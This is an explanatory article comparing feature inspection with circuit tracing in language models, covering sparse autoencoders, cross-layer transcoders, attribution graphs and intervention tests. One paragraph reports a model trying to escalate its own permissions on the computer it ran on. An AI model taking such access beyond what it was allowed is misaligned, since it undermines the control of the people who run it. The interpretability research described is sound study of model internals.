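# Circuit tracing compared with feature inspection in language models

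## Features, circuits and what feature inspection can show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design a language model's training process, but training produces the mechanisms inside the model, and developers mostly do not understand them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's work to reverse engineering. Researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

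Feature inspection and circuit tracing are two ways of studying the internal parts of a language model, which are called features. In feature inspection, a researcher takes features one at a time and describes each by the text on which it is active and the words it makes more likely. In circuit tracing, the researcher follows how features act on one another while the model answers one particular prompt. Circuit tracing depends on feature inspection, since nobody can read a diagram of interacting features without labels for them. It also takes much more work, which raises the question of what it adds.

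### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a later layer can use information that a much earlier layer added.

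A typical layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head's attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, determines how much the head reads from each position, and a separate set of weights determines what it copies. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. A normalisation step rescales the vector before each of these components.

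After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Logits are convenient to explain. For example, if a model continues "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San" with "Francisco", one can ask which earlier quantities raised the logit for "Francisco" above the logits for other tokens.

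### From neurons to features

Researchers began by studying individual neurons, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are no better as units of study. Some researchers have recently claimed that most neurons are interpretable, but the methods described here grew out of the view that most are not.

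The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular, and a model can give each concept one of these. The slight overlap between directions adds noise, which stays tolerable as long as only a few of the concepts are present at a time. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it seems to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.

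Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to train models with no superposition, but gave this up partly because neurons can mix concepts even without it. Their toy case has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

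They therefore left the model as it was and decomposed its activations afterwards, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network trained to rebuild a vector of activations x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the unit-length direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, which is zero or positive. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x), on the total activation. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. This objective does not include human concepts or the model's later use of x, so training does not directly select for features that match a concept and affect the output accordingly.

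The first dictionaries came from a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, many of them much easier to interpret than the neurons. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model of commercial size. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. For 82 per cent of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so the SAE was not simply reproducing individual neurons.

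These dictionaries are incomplete. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Dictionary size also affects which features appear. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest.

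### How researchers describe a feature

One feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary has become the standard illustration of feature inspection. To find out what it represents, Templeton and colleagues ran a large body of text through the model and collected the passages that activated the feature most strongly. Essentially all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand passages from 0 (unrelated to the proposed label) to 3 (a clean match). Passages with strong activation matched the label well. Weaker activation also occurred on passages about similar bridges, other monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The feature was also strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images.

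This tests specificity, meaning whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. It is harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of text about the bridge. A label based only on the top examples can also seem to fit a feature better than it does. According to a lay survey of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers later found that a feature labelled "God" could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, and sometimes on text with no visible connection.

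A standard description of a feature also lists the tokens it directly promotes. Researchers find these by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that lead straight to the logits, ignoring any effects through later layers. The clearest example is a feature for Arabic script in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was highly active. The feature gave most tokens a weight near zero and gave large positive weights to a small, separate cluster, mainly pieces of Arabic characters.

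Such a list can overstate what a feature does. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the feature may be active only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely. The calculation also treats normalisation as a fixed linear step, which may be a poor approximation. Bricken and colleagues tested their list by setting the feature to zero during a run, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, as the list suggested. But their model had only one layer, so the feature affected the logits directly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is in the middle of a deep model, and most of its influence may pass through later layers, which the list leaves out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that promoted tokens are usually more informative for features in late layers.

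Researchers can also test a feature by steering, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model runs and observing the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence for the feature's label. They had derived the label only from text where the feature was active, and it correctly predicted an effect in a conversation where the feature would normally have been off. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range that occurs in ordinary use. The experiment shows what the feature can cause, but not whether it contributed to any answer the model gave without steering.

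### Active features that do not affect the answer

On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the large dictionary is the one just described. The next four are features for the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. This list describes what the model represents at that point quite well, but it does not show which of the five features, if any, changed the next token.

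Templeton and colleagues compared how active features are with how much they affect the model's output, using the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly continues with "Sacramento". For each active feature, they set the activation to zero and recorded how the logit for "Sacramento" changed relative to the logit for "Albany", the most likely wrong capital. The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Three of these would have been hard to find by ranking features by activity, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. Using the gradient of the logit difference to approximate the result of switching each feature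 off takes less compute, and it found eight of the ten.

They then asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected continuation is "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition, while the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. The label "California" is equally accurate for both prompts, but the feature helps produce only one answer.

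Templeton and colleagues call the Sacramento example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison tokens, the method sometimes picked out features broadly related to trivia questions or geography, and on some prompts it found no features between those of the input and those of the output. They suspect that in those cases the interesting steps happened in layers they had not decomposed. The example shows that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect on some prompts, but not how often this happens.

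Ranking the five features by effect does not show the order in which they influence one another. Switching a feature off measures the sum of its effects along all routes, and since all five features come from the same layer, the dictionary does not contain the earlier and later stages at which one might have influenced another. The measurements fit a chain from Bryant to the Lakers to Los Angeles to California to Sacramento. They would fit equally well if the model went from Bryant to California in one step and the Lakers feature raised the logit by a separate route.

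A feature's label may also mislead about the direction of its effect. In Claude 3 Sonnet, amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model write a program with a security flaw. But blocking similar features in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it more aggressive, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of Anthropic's published safety assessment. These features, for security risks and unsafe code patterns, were active when the model took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to escalate its own permissions on the computer it was running on. The blog's interpretation is that they had helped the model recognise an action as risky and hold back. Researchers cannot tell from the activating text alone whether a feature causes a behaviour or restrains it, because either kind of feature would be active at the same moments.

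### Circuits and three levels of description

The list lacks a circuit, which is a set of features and the connections through which they affect one another to produce an output. Claims about features and circuits can concern three different levels, which are easy to confuse.

Feature inspection examines a feature's profile, which consists of the text that activates the feature and the tokens it directly promotes. The profile summarises the feature's behaviour over a large body of text but does not cover other features.

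The prompt-independent connections between features come from the model's weights. Suppose a source feature writes the direction d into the residual stream and a target feature in a later layer reads along the direction e. The product d · e, called the virtual weight, measures how strongly the source directly excites or inhibits the target. Ameisen and colleagues compute virtual weights with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate MLP layers. Interference makes it difficult to identify a model's circuits from these weights alone. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how strongly the two features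 are active together made the list much more sensible, but the new ranking depended heavily on those statistics and handled inhibition badly.

An interaction is the effect that a connection between features has on a particular prompt. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 onto a later feature for San Francisco. The bridge feature adds 2 to the San Francisco feature's input on a prompt where its activation is 4, and nothing on a prompt where it is off, though the weight is the same. Interactions also vary between prompts because attention heads carry a feature's output to other token positions, and their attention patterns depend on the text. Circuit tracing records the interactions behind one output in an attribution graph.

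Researchers sometimes loosely call feature inspection "static", referring to a feature's profile, and circuit tracing "dynamic", referring to how features interact on one prompt. But compiling a profile involves running the model on a lot of text, and an attribution graph is a fixed picture of a single run, with the attention patterns held constant. "Static" best describes the virtual weights, but usually neither label is applied to them.

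## How an attribution graph is built: completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues explain attribution graphs with the example of completing an acronym. They give a language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continues with "DAG". The model is a research transformer with 18 layers that Anthropic trained only to predict text. The acronym is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it. "DAG" is a single token for this model, so it has to find all three initials and put them in order before it writes any of them.

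A graph of this prompt should show where the initials come from and how the model combines them. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with features and calculate how strongly these features affect one another on the prompt. They then discard the parts that matter least and test the rest by changing features in the original model.

### Why transcoders replace sparse autoencoders

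An SAE covers only one point in a model, so researchers who build circuits from SAEs train at least one for each layer and measure how features in one layer affect features in the next. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built such circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Earlier work had built circuits from whole attention heads or neurons.

The MLPs between the SAEs make these effects hard to measure. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 3, and then outputs the excess. Two features each add 2 to its input. Either feature alone produces no output, but together they produce an output of 1. No single number describes how strongly the first feature acts on later ones, because its effect depends on whether the second is active. Measuring effects by switching features off one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each feature. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna,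 Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the gradient estimates that Marks and colleagues used are faster but lower in quality.

A transcoder avoids the problem by learning to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features. Each feature reads the input along one direction and writes another direction to the output. Once these features replace the MLP, no neuron lies between one feature's output and a later feature's input. The only nonlinear step left in the MLP's place is each feature's threshold, below which the feature stays off.

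Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this to split one feature's effect on another at a single token position into the earlier feature's activation and the virtual weight between the two. They also traced effects through attention heads by treating the attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with essentially the same method, extended to a different kind of transcoder.

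### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of a single layer. Graphs made from these per-layer transcoders tend to contain long chains of near-identical features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks whatever earlier layers wrote to it. The model has to amplify information repeatedly to keep it readable, and per-layer transcoders learn a separate feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. If a transcoder lacks the feature for one of these steps, the researcher can no longer trace the path back to the prompt.

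A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature do the work of such a chain. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l. The activations of the features that read there are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

where the rows of the encoder matrix Eₗ are the features' reading directions. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and turns it into zero otherwise. The CLT then estimates the MLP output at layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

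ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

The decoder matrix Dₖₗ contains the directions that features of layer k write at layer l. If yₗ is the true output of the MLP, training minimises

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₗᵢ‖ · aₗᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the layers. The second is a penalty that keeps most features off, where aₗᵢ is the activation of feature i at layer l, dₗᵢ is the list of directions that feature writes at any layer, and λ and c are constants chosen by the researcher. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty for a feature stops growing once the feature is clearly active, and the term roughly counts the active features. Without the factor ‖dₗᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

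The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, an average of 88 of which are active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, with 30 million features and an average of 235 active. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT for the 18-layer model reduces the seven-step chain to features at layer 1. For an analogy between capitals, the average path from prompt to output has 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

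Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the city and country features reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph gives the right answer through a different mechanism from the model's.

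### The local replacement model

Replacing each MLP's output with the CLT's estimate gives a replacement model that computes with features instead of MLP neurons. Small errors at each layer accumulate. Even with the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of a set of test prompts, so it is too inaccurate to explain why the original model wrote "DAG".

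Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers that normalisation divides each vector by, and the true output of every MLP. The local replacement model uses the recorded attention patterns and divisors as constants. At every layer and token position, it also adds the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that these differences are specific to one input, so the model is valid only for that input.

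On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model. This would be true with any transcoder, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Even if no feature were active, the added errors would contain the whole MLP output. The features might also reach the same values as the original model by different mechanisms, which would show only when a researcher changes something and the two models respond differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Researchers have to measure how far the two models diverge.

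Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the graph shows the information that attention heads carry between tokens but not why the heads attended to those tokens.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node. Output nodes are the candidates for the next token, here chiefly "DAG". A feature node is one feature active at one token position, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. Embedding nodes represent the prompt's tokens as the vectors that enter the model. Error nodes contain what the CLT did not reproduce at a given layer and position. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them, so a path traced back to an error node ends there without an explanation.

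Each edge from a feature has a weight equal to the direct effect of its source s on its target t:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. In full,

w(s→t) = Σₗ eₜ · Jₗ dₛₗ

dₛₗ is the direction the source writes at layer l, and eₜ is the direction along which the target reads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. Jₗ is a Jacobian, a matrix describing how a change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer l changes the stream at the target's position and layer. A Jacobian in an ordinary transformer is accurate only for very small changes, but Jₗ is exact for changes of any size because the local replacement model keeps the attention patterns and divisors constant and the calculation holds all other features fixed.

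The Jacobian is a sum over all routes from source to target. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head. A head multiplies the vector by its copying matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. The route that stays in the residual stream at every layer gives the virtual weight, while the routes through attention heads make w(s→t) vary with the prompt.

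In the acronym example, information about the initials has to pass through attention heads, because the words are at earlier positions than the output. Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and a head at the last token gives the position of "Digital" an attention weight of 0.5. After the head's copying matrix transforms the feature's direction, suppose its dot product with the reading direction of a later feature, which promotes tokens starting with D, is 0.6. This route then adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the later feature's input. If the head attended only to other words, this route would add nothing, even with the same features and model weights.

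For embedding and error nodes, a fixed vector replaces both the activation and the written direction. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold, including the share that comes from errors. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, a family of image generators. It uses the same decomposition and adds that it is informative even for a feature whose input stayed below zero.

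To find the edges into a target, software inserts the target's reading direction there and runs the calculation backwards through the frozen model, which yields a gradient at every earlier layer and position. Multiplying each gradient by the vector that the corresponding source writes gives all the edges into the target in one pass. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. For the Qwen-3 family of open models, Hanna and Ameisen report times from seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter version to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version.

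### Measuring influence along longer paths

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which parts matter, Ameisen and colleagues need a measure that includes indirect effects, because an edge gives only the direct effect, and a feature may act on the output mainly through other features.

They first replace every edge weight by its absolute value and then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. The normalised weights form a matrix A, in which each row belongs to a target and each column to a source. The matrix A contains the strengths of all one-step paths, A² those of all two-step paths, and so on, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. Adding all of these gives the influence matrix:

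B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here, I is the identity matrix. The second form gives the same result without summing the series term by term. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph has several output nodes, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

A toy graph with one output, two features (F1 and F2), one error node and one token shows how this works. The output receives 3 units from F2 and 1 from F1. F2 receives 2 units from F1 and 2 from the error node, and F1 receives everything from the token. After normalisation, the output receives 0.75 of its input from F2 and 0.25 from F1, F2 receives 0.5 from F1 and 0.5 from the error node, and F1 still receives all of its input from the token.

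| Node | Paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | direct: 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | direct: 0.25; through F2: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Error node | through F2: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Token | through F1: 0.25; through F1 and F2: 0.375 | 0.625 |

F1 supplies only a quarter of the output's direct input, but it also supplies half of F2's input, so its influence is 0.625, not far below F2's. Ranking features only by their direct edges to the output would underrate F1.

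Influence is always positive because the calculation uses absolute values. A feature that strongly suppresses "DAG" can therefore have as much influence as one that promotes it, and a researcher has to check the signed edges to tell them apart.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Every path traced backwards from the output ends at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens entirely through features. In the toy graph, the token's influence is 0.625 and the error node's is 0.375, so the score is 0.625. A path traced back through five features to an error node adds nothing to the score.

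The completeness score is more lenient, because it still counts the other steps of an explanation when an error node contributes to one of them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the average fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the toy graph, the fraction is 1 for the output, 0.5 for F2 and 1 for F1. If the output has a weight of 1, the average is (1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.625) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.625), or about 0.84.

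The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", per-layer transcoders and the CLT had nearly equal completeness scores (0.78 and 0.80) but replacement scores of 0.37 and 0.61. Longer paths have more steps at which an error can enter, and only the replacement score penalises a path for a single bad step.

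Neither score measures whether anyone has understood the features, because a feature counts as explained input whether its label is right, wrong or missing. More accurate reconstruction also does not always give higher scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* compared three kinds of SAE on 300 conversations, and the one that scored highest on both measures had a slightly larger reconstruction error per token than one of the others.

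### Pruning the graph

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two steps. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that account for about 80 per cent of the total. Then they score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges that account for about 98 per cent of the total score. In the toy graph, the edge from F1 to F2 scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The direct edge from F1 to the output scores 0.25, so it would be removed first.

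Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. What it removes still influenced the answer, so nodes that fall away count as errors when Ameisen and colleagues recalculate the scores. They compare several thresholds on a second acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
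|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, a person has to examine 55 nodes rather than 236, and completeness falls from 0.87 to 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues call the pruning thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths in a graph of readable size. Acronym prompts are short, and graphs for other prompts often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

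### Supernodes and the path to "DAG"

A researcher then labels the features in the pruned graph using the methods of feature inspection. Features in early layers are usually easy to label because they respond to particular words, and many features in late layers are easy because they promote particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give these late-layer features labels such as "say DAG". An underscore stands for any letter, so "say D_" features promote tokens that begin with D, and "say _A" features promote tokens with an A after the first letter. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and a researcher may also consider which other features they connect to when labeling them.

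Many of the labelled features have nearly the same role. Three features are active on "Digital" in the acronym prompt, and each responds to that word in different cases and contexts. These differences do not matter here, since the acronym uses only the word's first letter, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues group them into a single unit called a supernode. They group features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show about the mechanism.

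Researchers need supernodes partly because CLT features are often narrower than the concepts they have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, and features from larger CLTs tended to cover fewer.

Grouping is laborious and partly subjective. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it by clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed another method. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. They also do not calculate scores for their published simplified diagrams, because these deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem" in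 a graph about addition.

The graph for "DAG" has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for its initial in the correct position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These lead to features for longer parts of the answer, "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then to the output. The features for each word also have direct edges to the output that pass only through attention heads. Two other supernodes represent being inside an acronym and following an N at the start of one, and both promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends.

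Feature inspection alone could have found a "say DA_" feature and described the tokens it promotes. The graph also indicates that, on this prompt, the feature receives its input from the features for two particular words, and that the model assembles part of the acronym as an intermediate step. Both claims are hypotheses about the original model, because the graph's edges describe the local replacement model.

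### Testing the graph with interventions

Researchers test the hypothesis by intervening in the original model. The procedure is simple with per-layer transcoders. If z is the list of feature activations at one layer and z′ is the list with the desired changes, the researcher adds D(z′ − z) to the MLP's output, where D is the decoder matrix, and lets the rest of the model run.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, and adding its change at each one could count the same effect twice. In the original model, the MLP output at layer 3 may depend on the output at layer 2, so a change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3 before the researcher adds anything there. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

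Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature changed, and fix the outputs at those values. The model runs freely only after the last layer of the range. They keep the attention patterns from the unchanged prompt. An alternative, iterative patching, also recalculates the features inside the range. It captures more of the change's effects, but errors build up because the features must be repeatedly decoded and encoded.

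In constrained patching, the range of layers matters. The "Analytics" features affect the output mainly through the "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are in layer 13 and beyond. If the intervention's range ends before layer 13, these later features can respond to it. If the range also covers their layers, they keep their original effect and the intervention appears to do much less.

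Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time by setting each of its features to the negative of its original activation. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" in the same way had only a minor effect on the output. The "say _A" supernode contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six. Setting "say _A" to −5 times its original activation did change the output.

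These results are weaker evidence for the graph than they may seem. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed linear quantity, so an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The real test is whether interventions have the predicted indirect effects, for example whether suppressing "Digital" reduces "say DA_" by way of "say D_". The researchers also chose, for each supernode, the range of layers that suppressed the output most, which favours finding an effect. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

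A graph can also be used to predict which features should stay the same when others are suppressed, which can distinguish a chain from parallel paths. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph, one path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, and another runs from Jordan's name to features for basketball. If these were stages of one chain, suppressing the earlier stage should greatly weaken the later one. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode strongly affected the output but had a comparatively small effect on the other supernode, which fits two parallel paths.

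### The cost of training and the open tools

Most of the computation goes into training the CLT, before any graph is built. A CLT has as many encoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, but its number of decoder weights is larger by a factor of about half the number of layers, or roughly nine in an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres. A CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. They found CLTs at least comparable to per-layer transcoders for the same amount of training computation, because a CLT needs fewer features to do as well, but they also expect per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons to produce useful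 graphs.

At first, the method was published without public code. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship programme. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where users can generate a graph for their own prompt, group its features and run interventions without writing code. According to Hanna and colleagues, earlier open software for feature circuits handled models of up to 2 billion parameters and required a dataset for each task, while circuit-tracer needs only a single prompt and handles models of up to 14 billion. The library relies on other software to train transcoders.

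The choice of models depends on which transcoders somebody has already trained. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists CLTs for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). It lists only per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 models and Gemma 3 (up to 27 billion). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses per-layer transcoders to trace how a version of Gemma 3 handles images together with text.

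Training a CLT has also become easier. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, March 2026) presents an open library for training CLTs, labelling their features automatically and building graphs. They used it to train a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s. The recorded activations would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced them to about 4. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they still minimise reconstruction error instead.

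## Two features for "green": telling apart features that look the same

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a language model for a one-word answer to "What is the color of grass?", and it answered "Green". Two of the active features in its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) looked nearly identical under feature inspection. Computer code mentioning green activated both features most strongly, and almost all the tokens they directly promoted were related to green. Both were active on the same token of the prompt and came from similar middle layers. A researcher who knew only this would probably conclude that both features contributed to the answer.

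Suppressing one of them, Feature B, changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other, Feature A, had no effect. To find out why, Goel and colleagues looked at each one's downstream features, the later features it connects to most strongly. Feature A connects mainly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in web pages and other software. Some of these features predict the next digits of a code, and others recognise the syntax for setting a colour. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

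If this explanation is right, Feature A should matter when the answer is a hex code. When Goel and colleagues asked "What is the hex value of green?" and suppressed Feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is better evidence than the original contrast because they chose the new prompt based on the downstream features, and the prediction could have failed. Feature A's label was accurate, but it omitted the fact that the feature mostly matters when the model writes colours as numbers.

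### Ranking ten groups of similar features

One pair of features could be a lucky find, so Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar standard descriptions, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, then ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. They varied how much information Claude received about the features.

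One group, from the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", had three features that seemed related to blue. The first feature's activating text, promoted tokens and downstream features all concerned naming the colour blue. The second also promoted "blue", but its downstream features concerned the red, green and blue values that computers use to specify colours. On a second look, its activating text was also about these three colours as a set. The third was a more general colour feature, judging by its activating text and downstream features. Of the three, only the first changed the answer when suppressed, from "blue" to "red". A careful reader could have ruled out the third feature from its activating text alone, but the second was much easier to recognise with the list of downstream features.

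Each ranking's score is the normalised rank of the correct feature, (r − 1) / (n − 1), where r is the feature's position in the ranking and n is the number of features in the group. Opus 4.7 scores 0 for ranking the correct feature first and 1 for ranking it last. Random rankings would average 0.5. The order of the options can affect a model's choice, so Goel and colleagues presented the correct feature twice in each possible position, which gave six to ten rankings per group. The last column below converts the average scores into positions in a group of five, where random rankings would average 3.

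| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Position among five |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

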